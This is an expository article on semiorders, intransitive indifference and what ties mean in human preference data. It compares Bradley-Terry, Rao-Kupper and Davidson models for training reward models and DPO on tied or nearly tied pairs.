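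Reward modelling makes much the same assumption when it gives equal reward gaps to pairs with equal choice rates. The assumption fails for Thurstone's three specimens.

### 401 cups of coffee

Standard utility theory assumes that indifference is transitive, so a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Options then fall into classes whose members are equally good, just as all points on a map's contour line are equally high. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) objected that transitive indifference requires people to detect every difference in utility, however small. The economist W. E. Armstrong had already questioned the assumption in 1939.

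Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example. Find someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Prepare 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400, and put

$$\left(1 + \frac{i}{100}\right)x$$

grams of sugar in cup $i$, where $x$ is the weight of one cube. Cup 0 holds one cube and cup 400 holds five. Neighbouring cups differ by a hundredth of a cube, which nobody can taste, so the person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between cups 0 and 2, then between cups 0 and 3, and eventually between cups 0 and 400. But they prefer cup 0. Suzuki compares this to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, although removing all of them does.

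### Semiorders

Luce's solution keeps the utilities and adds a threshold $\delta > 0$:

$$x \succ y \;\text{ if and only if }\; u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

Under this rule, a person is indifferent between two options when the two options' utilities are within $\delta$ of each other. This kind of preference relation is a *semiorder*.

Strict preference remains transitive. If $u(x)$ exceeds $u(y)$ by more than $\delta$, and $u(y)$ exceeds $u(z)$ by more than $\delta$, then $u(x)$ exceeds $u(z)$ by more than $2\delta$. But indifference is not transitive. If three versions of the curry recipe have utilities 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and the threshold is 1, a reader is indifferent between the first and second, and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. A single threshold on a single scale never produces a cycle of strict preferences, but applying thresholds to one attribute after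 another can, as in Tversky's lexicographic semiorder.

Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, define semiorders without mentioning numbers. For any options $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, three conditions must hold:

- No option is preferred to itself.
- If $w \succ x$ and $y \succ z$, then $w \succ z$ or $y \succ x$.
- If $w \succ x$ and $x \succ y$, then $w \succ z$ or $z \succ y$.

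The threshold rule implies all three conditions. In the last one, for example, $u(w)$ exceeds $u(y)$ by more than $2\delta$, so any $z$ must be more than $\delta$ below $w$ or more than $\delta$ above $y$. The converse is harder to prove. Scott and Suppes showed that if a person's preferences over a finite set satisfy the three conditions, some assignment of utilities reproduces them exactly with a fixed threshold of 1.

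The threshold can be constant even if people's sensitivity varies. A hundredth of a cube is 1% of the sugar in cup 0 but only 0.2% of the sugar in cup 400, so under Weber's law the jnd in grams grows along the row. The theorem allows the utility scale to stretch or shrink until every jnd has the same length. Fechner did something similar, but the theorem only guarantees that suitable numbers exist, not that they measure what the person feels.

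The proof also shows how to rank options that a person cannot tell apart directly. Let recipes A, A* and B have utilities 0, 0.3 and 1.2, again with a threshold of 1. The reader is indifferent between A and A*, and between A* and B, but prefers B to A. A* must rank above A because the reader prefers B to A but not to A*. Scott and Suppes order all the options this way, by comparing which others the person prefers to each option and which others the person likes less. Two options are perfect substitutes only if the person is indifferent between each of them and exactly the same options.

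### Hard thresholds and smooth probabilities

Luce described the semiorder as a "non-statistical" analogue of the just noticeable difference. It has no noise, so a difference below the threshold never affects the person's judgment. If they have to choose anyway and guess, they pick each option half the time, and repeating the comparison can't show which has the higher utility. Under Bradley-Terry, even a tiny difference in utility shifts the choice probability, so enough repetitions will show which option is better.

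The table uses eleven responses, each with a reward 0.1 higher than the one before. It compares the Bradley-Terry model with a hard-threshold model, in which the annotator picks either response with equal probability when the reward gap is below 0.5 and always picks the better one otherwise.

| | One step (gap 0.1) | All ten steps (gap 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Better response chosen, Bradley-Terry | 52.5% | 73.1% |
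| Better response chosen, hard threshold | 50% | 100% |
| Judgments needed under Bradley-Terry | about 1,600 | about 19 |

The last row gives the number of independent judgments at which the expected lead over an even split equals two standard errors. This number rises steeply for small gaps because the information in one judgment shrinks with the square of the distance from 50% (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, 2026). Halving that distance quadruples the necessary sample. The paper warns that an inconclusive comparison is not evidence that two models are equally good, since the evaluators may have collected too few judgments.

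Experiments on the senses favour the smooth curve. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, presented in 1884, Peirce and Jastrow challenged the assumption that people cannot distinguish two stimuli that differ by less than a fixed ratio. They made small changes in pressure and required an answer every time, even when the subject felt no difference. The answers were still right more often than chance would predict.

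Under Bradley-Terry, exact indifference is transitive. If A and B have equal scores, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. But nobody can observe a probability of exactly 50%, so developers have to call a pair tied when the probability falls within some band around one half, and the resulting judgments form a semiorder again. If they count only probabilities above 75% as preferences, the reward gap must exceed ln 3. Bradley-Terry can also describe the coffee drinker. With a reward gap of 0.01 between neighbouring cups, they would choose the less sweet neighbour 50.25% of the time, and would choose cup 0 over cup 400 in 98% of comparisons.

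### Merging ties and missing slow changes

A tie is better treated as evidence that the gap between two responses is small than as evidence that there is no gap, because small gaps can add up. Suppose a developer gives A, B and C the same score because annotators cannot separate A from B, or B from C. With enough intermediate responses, this approach would give the best response the same score as the worst. Training every tie towards a probability of exactly 50% has the same effect. If the data contain only neighbouring pairs from the chain of eleven responses, each with a soft label of 0.5, the best fit gives all eleven the same score. It then predicts an even split between the first and the last, although annotators would choose the last 73% of the time.

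The same problem can hide a gradual decline in a language model. Suppose each new version is worse than the one before by a reward gap of 0.1, and the developers collect 400 judgments to compare each version with its predecessor. The older version wins about 52.5% of the time. Two standard errors are 5 percentage points, so most of these tests will miss the difference. After ten updates, the original version would beat the current one 73% of the time, which 400 judgments would easily detect. Developers can guard against this with little extra work by also comparing every version with a fixed older one.

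Training can also act on differences that an annotator would hardly notice. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of $d = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{d/\beta} = e$, or about 2.7, whether the gap reflects real quality or a slight bias.

### A test with robot videos

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can tell options apart in preference learning for robots. Five participants watched 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot and judged which video in each pair was closer to a reference video, or answered "Can't decide". The robots differed in body height and tilt, and the researchers told participants to consider both but let them decide how to weigh them.

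The researchers measured each robot's distance from the target, with both features scaled from 0 to 1, and took the difference between the two distances. For example, a robot that matches the target and one that stands 16 centimetres too high with a 4-degree tilt differ by 0.42. When the difference was small, participants could not decide on about 60% of pairs. When it was above 0.4, they always decided. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right above 0.3.

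Participants declined to choose on 60% of the small-difference pairs and were 80% accurate on the rest. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed on the ones they declined, only about 62% of their answers on these pairs would have been correct, and the data would not have shown which answers were guesses.

With only five participants, the exact figures are uncertain. The gradual rise in decisions does not rule out hard thresholds, because five people with different hard thresholds would also produce a gradual average. Some of the undecided answers may also have come from people who could see the difference between two robots but judged them equally far from the target, for example because one was too tall and the other too tilted.

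DAPPER uses the undecided answers to train a second model to predict whether a person can judge a given pair. It favours pairs it predicts people can judge, and rewards the robot for behaviour that is easy to distinguish from its earlier attempts. In later experiments, Kadokawa and colleagues replaced the participants with a simulated annotator that had a hard threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. At the highest threshold, the version without the reward for distinguishable behaviour needed more than three times as many queries as the full system. The advantage may differ with real people, who sometimes judge correctly below the threshold and sometimes make mistakes.

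### Models with an explicit threshold

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) turns Luce's rule into a learning model. A stated preference means that the utilities of the two options differ by more than $\delta$, and "no noticeable difference" means that they differ by at most $\delta$. In the paper's example, Alice compares 19 pairs of home temperatures. She slightly prefers 19°C to both 15°C and 21°C, but the differences are below her threshold, so these two pairs are recorded as indiscernible and the other 17 as preferences.

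The model gives probability zero to any data that break these constraints. If Alice preferred 20°C to 18°C on one day and 18°C to 20°C on the next, no utilities would fit. Benavoli and Azzimonti instead use Thurstone's normal curve for cases where she must choose even between options she can't tell apart. Its noise parameter plays a similar role to the threshold.

Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, combine a threshold with noise. Preferential Bayesian optimization searches for the best settings of a recipe or a machine by asking a person to compare results. In their model, the person perceives the utility difference $\Delta$ plus normal noise, and reports a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ in either direction. If each result's impression has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability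 of preferring the first is

$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - \gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Replacing $\Delta$ with $-\Delta$ gives the probability of preferring the second, and the remaining probability goes to "indifferent". The table uses $\gamma = 0.5$, with utility in units where $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$.

| Difference in favour of the first | Prefers first | Indifferent | Prefers second |
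|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 1 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Repeated comparisons can again reveal which option is better, even when the difference is below the threshold. At a true difference of 0.1, about 56% of the stated preferences favor the better option. The share of ties falls as the difference grows, so it also helps estimate its size. Rao and Kupper's model for ties adds a similar threshold to the Bradley-Terry model.

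The scales of utility, noise and the threshold still cannot be estimated separately, because doubling all three changes no probability. Erarslan and colleagues therefore fix the noise and learn the threshold relative to it. They tested the method on seven standard optimization problems with a simulated judge who was indifferent in roughly 10 to 35% of random comparisons. Learning the threshold gave better final recommendations on all seven than fixing it at zero. On one problem, the share of random pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 82% to 90%. The test favoured the method, because the simulated judge followed the same model that the method assumes. When the judge was never indifferent, an older method without a threshold found better solutions.

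They also tried the method on a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes. Three operators each compared every new sample with the previous one while it was still warm. Over 30 rounds, each operator reported indifference two to four times, and all were satisfied with the final product. None found settings they preferred in a few further attempts of their own, but the trial had no control group.

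### From weights to text

Weber could express his results in grams because a scale measures weight independently of anyone's judgment. Text quality has no such measure. A jnd of 1.10 in reward follows from the Bradley-Terry formula and the 75% criterion, so it is a convention rather than a finding about readers. Weber's law also has no direct counterpart for text, though one could test whether an extra sentence is easier to notice in a four-line recipe than in a full-page one. The argument about intransitive indifference applies to text more easily, since it requires only that people fail to notice sufficiently small differences.

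Counting changed words doesn't measure the difference between two texts as reliably as grams measure a difference in weight. Removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. Readers also react to wording itself, which a threshold based only on differences in meaning would miss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who rated two equivalent requests about sabotaging boron controls at 100 and 0 on a 100-point scale, although they differed only in their technical terms.

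Differences are also easier to notice in text than in weights, because readers can compare two responses word by word. They may still have no reason to prefer one. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) compares how often listeners can tell two audio recordings apart with how often they prefer one for everyday listening, and lets them answer "no preference". Annotation studies for language models could also separate these questions by asking people first what differs between two responses and then which is better.

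Erarslan and colleagues report that operators in the food trial, especially inexperienced ones, often could not choose between two samples that were poor in different ways. Under a threshold model, this indecision implies that the two utilities are close. But an operator may have noticed every difference and not known how to weigh toughness against gumminess.

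## What a tie can mean

A recorded tie shows only that the annotator named no winner, which can happen for at least four reasons.

- *Equally good*: two curry recipes match in every step and quantity, but one says "coriander" and the other "cilantro". The annotator sees the difference and does not care.
- *Unnoticed difference*: two full-page recipes are identical except that one asks for a tablespoon of salt and the other for a teaspoon. The annotator skims past it.
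- *Conflict*: a user wants comments on a poem. A frank response finds the main flaw, and a gentle one encourages the user but misses it. The annotator values both honesty and kindness and cannot say which should count for more.
- *No view*: two responses disagree about Portuguese inheritance tax, and the annotator knows nothing about it.

Pointing out the salt would settle the second pair at once, and a tax lawyer could settle the last. Neither would help with the poem, because the annotator already knows everything relevant. Annotators may often lack a view, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that many stored annotations do not come from a well-formed preference.

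### Conflict and indifference at the same reward gap

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 people, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Someone might be unable to choose in both cases, because the options matter a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second.

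In their model, a person has several priorities. Let $w_j$ be the weight of priority $j$, and let $\Delta_j$ be how much better the first option does on it. Two sums then matter:

$$T = \sum_j w_j\,|\Delta_j|, \qquad N = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j.$$

$T$ is the total evidence in both directions, and $N$ is what remains after the two sides cancel. If $T$ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If $T$ is above it but $N$ is small relative to $T$, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a preference.

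Suppose honesty and kindness each have weight one half. The frank response is ahead by 0.8 on honesty and behind by 0.8 on kindness, so $T = 0.8$ and $N = 0$. If two versions of the frank response differ by a word, one might be ahead by 0.05 on honesty and behind by 0.05 on kindness, so $T = 0.05$ and $N = 0$. With both thresholds at 0.25, a value from the paper's simulations, the first pair is a conflict and the second is indifference. The difference in scalar reward depends only on $N$, so it is zero for both pairs. Setting both thresholds to zero reduces the model to Bradley-Terry.

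People show signs of conflict when they have to choose. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of them hesitated, went back and forth or showed some other sign of indecision at least once.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers test whether two options are really equal by improving one slightly and seeing if that settles the choice. Ronald de Sousa discussed a version in 1974, about a woman who cannot choose between her virtue and $1,000. She would rather have $1,500 than $1,000, yet she does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue, so she does not value her virtue and $1,000 equally. Joseph Raz later compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and Ruth Chang named the argument the "small improvement argument". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable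 Values*, the idea appeared earlier in decision theory, where Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Call the frank response F, the gentle one G, and the frank one with a typo corrected F+. The argument has four premises:

1. The annotator prefers neither F nor G.
2. The annotator prefers F+ to F.
3. The annotator does not prefer F+ to G.
4. If F and G were equally good, the annotator would prefer F+ to G, because F+ is better than F.

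So F and G are not equally good. Since the annotator also prefers neither to the other, they are incomparable. A reward model cannot represent this, because if it gave F and G equal scores, it would predict that F+ beats both equally often.

The fourth premise assumes a form of transitivity, which one can reject instead. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, runs the argument in reverse by assuming that people always either prefer one option or are indifferent. The first three premises then show that the annotator is indifferent between F and G and that transitivity fails. The argument therefore cannot establish incomparability unless one already has a reason to trust transitivity more than that assumption.

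Under Luce's threshold, transitivity could fail here even if the responses lie on a single scale. Suppose F, G and F+ have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and the annotator notices only differences greater than 1. They prefer F+ to F, because the difference is 1.2, but they cannot tell F from G or F+ from G, because those differences are 0.5 and 0.7. The first three premises therefore all hold.

A second improvement makes the test stricter. Suppose the annotator prefers F+ to F, and prefers a further improved F++ to F+. If the annotator does not prefer G to F, Scott and Suppes's third condition for a semiorder requires them to prefer F++ to G. If they still cannot choose between F++ and G, a single scale with a fixed threshold does not explain the tie.

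But the threshold may vary. Near-duplicates are easier to compare than unrelated texts, so a corrected typo may be obvious next to the original but go unnoticed in a comparison with G. Breaking the tie would then take more than two corrections. Developers who want to use the test would learn more by measuring how large an improvement it takes to break a tie than by trying a single improvement.

Ignorance can produce the same three judgments. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, imagine two carrots, one locked in a safe. Nobody can tell which is longer, but either one is longer or they are equal. They argue that many alleged cases of incomparability mistake an unknown ranking for the absence of one. The annotator with no view on Portuguese tax is in this position. They would prefer the first answer with a typo corrected to the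 original, but still couldn't choose between the corrected version and the second answer. The small-improvement test therefore cannot distinguish conflict from the lack of a view.

For the remaining hard cases, where more facts would not help, Flanigan and Halstead assume that "better" is a vague word like "bald" and adopt a theory on which vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On this theory, even F and G have a ranking. Chang instead holds that such options are comparable through a fourth relation, "on a par", in addition to better, worse and equal. The dispute matters less to developers than to philosophers, because a ranking that nobody can know cannot serve as a training label.

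### Telling indifference from indecisiveness by choices

Economists have tried to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness without asking people how they feel. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that this can sometimes be done from choices alone. Their method needs sets of more than two options, and people must be allowed to pick more than one.

Suppose an annotator accepts both F and G when offered the two, and is then offered F, G and F+. If they consider F and G equally good, they will choose only F+, which is better than both. If they are indecisive, they will reject F, because F+ is plainly better, but keep G along with F+. Under Eliaz and Ok's rule, accepting both F and G in one set but keeping G and rejecting F in another shows indecisiveness, because a person who is indifferent between two options always accepts or rejects them together.

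The rule works only if indifference is transitive. The annotator with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1.2 would also reject F and keep G and F+, so the rule would classify a failure to notice a difference as indecisiveness. Another weakness is that the same choices always fit a person who is indecisive wherever the rule finds indifference.

Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards, and could select as many pairs as they liked. One group had to select something from each menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now" at a small expected cost. After exclusions, each group had just under 140 people.

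| Answer on two-option menus | Free to defer | Had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Selected one | 75% | 84% |
| Selected both | 14% | 16% |
| Deferred | 12% | not offered |

In the group that could not defer, the share of choices for a single option was 9 points higher than in the group that could, while the share selecting both options was less than 3 points higher. The groups contained different people, so this compares only averages, but it suggests that a tie button alone would miss much of the indecision and that the dataset would record it as preference.

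People who could defer also chose more consistently. About 13% of them made choices that fitted a single ranking perfectly, with ties allowed, compared with 4% of those who had to choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had found a similar effect in choices between headphones in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022).

Gerasimou then looked for the model that best fitted each person's 50 decisions, allowing up to 10 to deviate. Eliaz and Ok's rule applies to people who pick whatever no other option beats. Nineteen people fitted that model best, but only six of them had the kind of preferences the rule requires. Indifference and indecisiveness were easier to tell apart among people who deferred whenever no option was at least as good as all the others. These people are indecisive between two options if they never choose either while the other is available. Of the 38 people who fitted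 this second model best, 30 showed both indifference and indecisiveness. One of them fitted it perfectly, choosing both cards in three of the gift-card pairs and deferring on the other three.

In Gerasimou's 2026 summary of the study, models with incomplete preferences best explain the choices of 22% of participants, and ordinary utility maximization those of 33%. None of the models fitted the remaining 45% or so well. The study used six options and 50 menus per person, far more than a preference dataset collects for any prompt. Developers could run a similar design on a small sample of prompts to estimate how many ties in the full dataset reflect indecision.

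### Draws on model leaderboards

Arena's users can also declare a draw. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign of equal strength and move the two models' ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned this practice using three public datasets: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search models and 30,000 between models that accept images. Roughly 30 to 40% of the battles in each dataset were draws.

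They went through the battles in order and predicted each outcome, draws included, from the ratings at that point. Then they repeated this without updating the ratings after draws. Accuracy rose under all four rating systems, in relative terms by an average of 0.5% for TrueSkill and up to 3.0% for Elo. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy went from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

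Two models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to draw than two with very different ratings. The chance of a draw depended more on the query. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries it rated very easy, and 1.35 times as likely on those it rated highly objective.

If a strong model and a weak one both name Paris as the capital of France, the user is right to declare a draw, because the responses are equally good even though the models are not. The study shows that a draw is weak evidence that two *models* are equal. It does not show that the two *responses* were unequal, so it gives no reason to remove ties from the training data of a reward model, which scores responses. How a loss should use those ties is a separate question. Tang and colleagues put all draws into one category, so their data cannot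 show how many came from two good answers, two bad ones or a user who could not decide.

### Choosing which answers to offer

When undecided annotators are forced to choose, how they break the tie can distort what a model learns. Flanigan and Si simulated people who weigh five features when allocating a scarce resource. When undecided, these people flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. The average decision lost at most 2.6% of the available utility range, but the worst decisions lost 17 to 39%.

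In a second simulation, people could report that they were undecided. With moderate thresholds and 100 questions, the error in the weights was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. It was 0.16 under forced choice, even though the simulated people answered exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer narrows down the weights more than a choice does, because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced or that little is at stake, whereas a choice shows only which side is ahead.

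*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards ties on the grounds that including them can only lower the information per judgment. The two papers have different aims. A tie helps to estimate how much each feature matters, but not to establish which of two language models is ahead.

Offering separate answers for conflict and indifference made almost no difference to learning speed in the simulation. It may still be worthwhile, because the trained model should behave differently in the two cases. It can give either response when people are indifferent, but it might do better to ask the user what they want when people are conflicted.

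| Answers offered | What developers can recover | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| First, second | The winner on clear pairs and, with many repeats, a choice rate near one half | All four states, and weak preferences |
| First, second, tie | Which pairs have no winner for the annotator | All four states |
| First, second, both good, both bad | Also whether the tied responses are acceptable | All four states, under either tie button |
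| First, second, tie, cannot compare | Incomparability, if annotators use the buttons as intended | Equality with unnoticed differences; conflict with no view |

"Both good" and "both bad" record whether the two responses meet an acceptable standard. Comparisons alone can't show this, because reward scores have no natural zero. These answers would also help test Tang and colleagues' explanation, since draws on very easy queries should mostly be "both good" if it is right. But an annotator can find both responses good and still prefer one, so it is better to ask about quality in a separate question than to offer these answers in place of a choice.

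An annotator who answers "cannot compare" may be torn between the two responses or may have no view about them. Flanigan and Si's learner treats an undecided answer as evidence about the annotator's priorities. But if the annotator is undecided because they know nothing about Portuguese tax, the answer is no evidence of their priorities, and the pair should go to another annotator. Two buttons would separate these cases, one labelled "each is better in some way, and I can't weigh them" and the other "I don't know enough to judge".

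An annotator who skims past the tablespoon of salt will sincerely answer "equally good", so no answer option can identify ties caused by unnoticed differences. Developers can estimate how common these ties are by highlighting the differences in a sample of tied pairs and asking annotators to compare them again.

Annotators may also use the extra buttons to avoid the effort of deciding, which Flanigan and Si's simulations don't account for. Gerasimou discouraged this by attaching a cost to deferral. Developers could instead ask anyone who reports a conflict to name one way in which each response is better. Reporting a conflict should then take about as much effort as choosing.

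## Training on tied and nearly tied pairs

Suppose an annotator compares two versions of the chickpea curry and says neither is better. Developers training a reward model or running DPO have five main ways to treat this pair.

- *Force a winner*: make the annotator pick anyway, or flip a coin, and store the result like any other choice.
- *Drop the pair*: leave it out of the training data.
- *Use a soft label*: keep the pair and train towards a preference probability of 0.5.
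- *Model the tie*: replace Bradley-Terry with a model that gives a tie its own probability.
- *Select ties*: train only on those ties that would correct a fault in the model.

Modelling ties requires a formula for how often people declare them. Two formulas from the statistics of paired comparisons are in common use, and they imply different effects when developers drop ties.

### Rao-Kupper: a tie is a difference below a threshold

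In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold like the one Erarslan and colleagues use to the Bradley-Terry model. The noise is logistic instead of normal, so an annotator perceives $d + \varepsilon$, where $d$ is the reward gap and $\varepsilon$ follows the logistic distribution. The annotator picks the first response if this value is above a threshold $\alpha$, picks the second if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie. Therefore

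$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = P(\varepsilon > \alpha - d) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-d - \alpha).$$

The tie gets the remaining probability. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, subtracting the two expressions from 1 gives

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha).$$

Setting the threshold $\alpha = \ln \nu$ to 0 removes ties and gives the Bradley-Terry model. Two equally good responses tie with probability $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$, so they tie half the time when $\nu = 3$, or $\alpha = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

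### Davidson: a tie that leaves Luce's odds alone

Roger Davidson started in 1970 from Luce's choice axiom. As Chen and colleagues explain, he kept the requirement that the odds of choosing one option over the other equal the ratio of their weights, which the Rao-Kupper model violates. He added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

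$$\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = e^{d}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\eta\,\sqrt{P(y_1 \succ y_2)\,P(y_2 \succ y_1)}.$$

The first condition holds if the win probabilities are $c\,e^{d/2}$ and $c\,e^{-d/2}$ for some number $c$. Their geometric mean is then $c$, so the tie has probability $2\eta c$. The three probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes $c$ and gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\eta}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\eta}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\eta}.$$

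The formula reduces to Bradley-Terry when $\eta = 0$, and equally good responses tie half the time when $\eta = 1$. One can read it as Luce's rule applied to three options, with the weight of a tie depending on the average reward of the two responses.

With $\eta = 1$, the win probability is $\sigma(d/2)^2$ and the tie probability is $2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2)$. These are the same probabilities we would get by making two independent Bradley-Terry judgments, each with half the gap, and declaring a tie if they disagree.

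In both models, ties become rarer as the gap grows, so the models are hard to distinguish on a plot of tie rates. A better test uses pairs that annotators have judged many times. Under Rao-Kupper, the tie rate divided by the product of the two win rates is the same for every pair, whereas under Davidson the *square* of the tie rate divided by that product is constant.

### What happens to a reward gap of 1

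Suppose the true gap between two responses is 1, and two equally good responses would tie half the time. The table shows the gap a Bradley-Terry model would fit to many judgments of this pair. The last row is a simpler case where annotators call half of all pairs a tie, regardless of the gap, and otherwise choose as Bradley-Terry predicts.

| How ties arise | Better / tie / worse | Fitted gap, ties split at random | Fitted gap, ties dropped |
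|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Davidson, η = 1 | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the gap | 36.6% / 50.0% / 13.4% | 0.47 | 1.00 |

For the first row, splitting the ties evenly gives the better response 68.3% of the wins, or log odds of 0.77. Dropping the ties leaves 47.5 wins for every 10.9 losses, or log odds of 1.47.

Splitting ties at random shrinks the estimated gap in every row, because it adds random answers to the data. The effect of dropping ties depends on how they arose. If annotators choose a response only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, dropping ties makes the gap look bigger than it is, because large perceived differences usually favour the better response. Under Davidson's model, the decisive answers follow Luce's odds by construction, so dropping ties loses data but creates no bias. The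 same is true if annotators press the tie button because they know nothing about the subject, provided their ignorance is unrelated to the gap.

These errors carry over to the language model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the true gap would multiply the odds of the better response by about 7. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the factor falls to about 5 if developers split ties and rises to 19 if they drop them.

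Under Davidson's model with $\eta = 1$, splitting the ties exactly halves every gap, so a lower $\beta$ can correct for it. Under Rao-Kupper with $\nu = 3$, no single $\beta$ can correct every gap, because splitting the ties shrinks small gaps by a quarter but reduces a gap of 3 only to 2.54.

### The bias from forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved the general result for forced winners under the Rao-Kupper model. They assume that an annotator who would have declared a tie picks either response with equal probability. The gap fitted by Bradley-Terry is then

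$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1 + \nu^2)\,e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu\,e^{-d}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the fitted gap is too close to zero. The error never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 when $\nu = 3$. An error of this size can still matter because most gaps in preference data are small. The paper cites ten reward models that other researchers trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models' average gap was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs.

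Some of those pairs look like ties. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The average gap between these responses across the ten models was 0.003. But the average gap was zero for two answers about *Oliver Twist* that a reader could easily tell apart, one a list of themes and the other a rambling paragraph about poverty.

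Because $\hat d$ always increases with $d$, one can invert the formula to recover $d$ from $\hat d$. Liu, Ge and Zhu use this to correct the loss for datasets that contain no ties. However, the correction requires a value for $\nu$, and one cannot infer from forced choices alone how often annotators would have declared a tie.

The assumption of random guessing matters just as much. If annotators without a tie button instead follow their slight leaning, picking the first response whenever $d + \varepsilon$ is above zero, their forced choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with no bias. In the worked example, about 62% of the Rao-Kupper ties lean towards the better response. Forced choices under Davidson's model are also unbiased if annotators obey Luce's axiom, because removing the tie button should leave the odds between the two responses unchanged. Peirce and Jastrow's subjects were right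 more often than chance even when they felt no difference, which suggests that real forced choices fall between these cases and pure guessing. If a dataset has a fitted gap of 1 and its annotators followed their leanings, correcting for random guessing with $\nu = 3$ would wrongly raise the gap to 1.29.

A forced choice may also depend on something irrelevant. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports this in AI judges that had to name the better of two student essays.

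The largest position effect in the paper's fitted models was 2.6 on the reward scale, which means a judge comparing two equally good essays would favour the same position 93% of the time. The effect may be smaller in people, but breaking ties by position adds a false preference to the data instead of noise that averages out.

### Soft labels

A soft label avoids asking for a guess. Let $z$ be the training target, equal to 1 if the first response wins, 0 if the second wins and ½ for a tie. The loss for one pair becomes

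$$-z\,\log\sigma(d) - (1 - z)\,\log\sigma(-d).$$

For a tie, this is lowest at $d = 0$. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the equivalent practice in earlier leaderboard rankings, which counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

The loss is linear in $z$, so a target of ½ has the same average effect as a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. Soft labels therefore shrink the gaps as much as random splitting does, to 0.77 and 0.50 in the worked example, but they remove the noise of the coin flips. In the Rao-Kupper case, the label's variance falls from 0.22 to 0.11, so about 52 judgments with soft labels estimate the average as precisely as 100 with coin flips.

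Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) generalise this advantage in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They prove that replacing binary labels with finer ones reduces the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee on unseen data. In their experiments, finer labels made reward models more accurate on data both like and unlike the training set. They also found that, for a fixed number of training examples, including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model.

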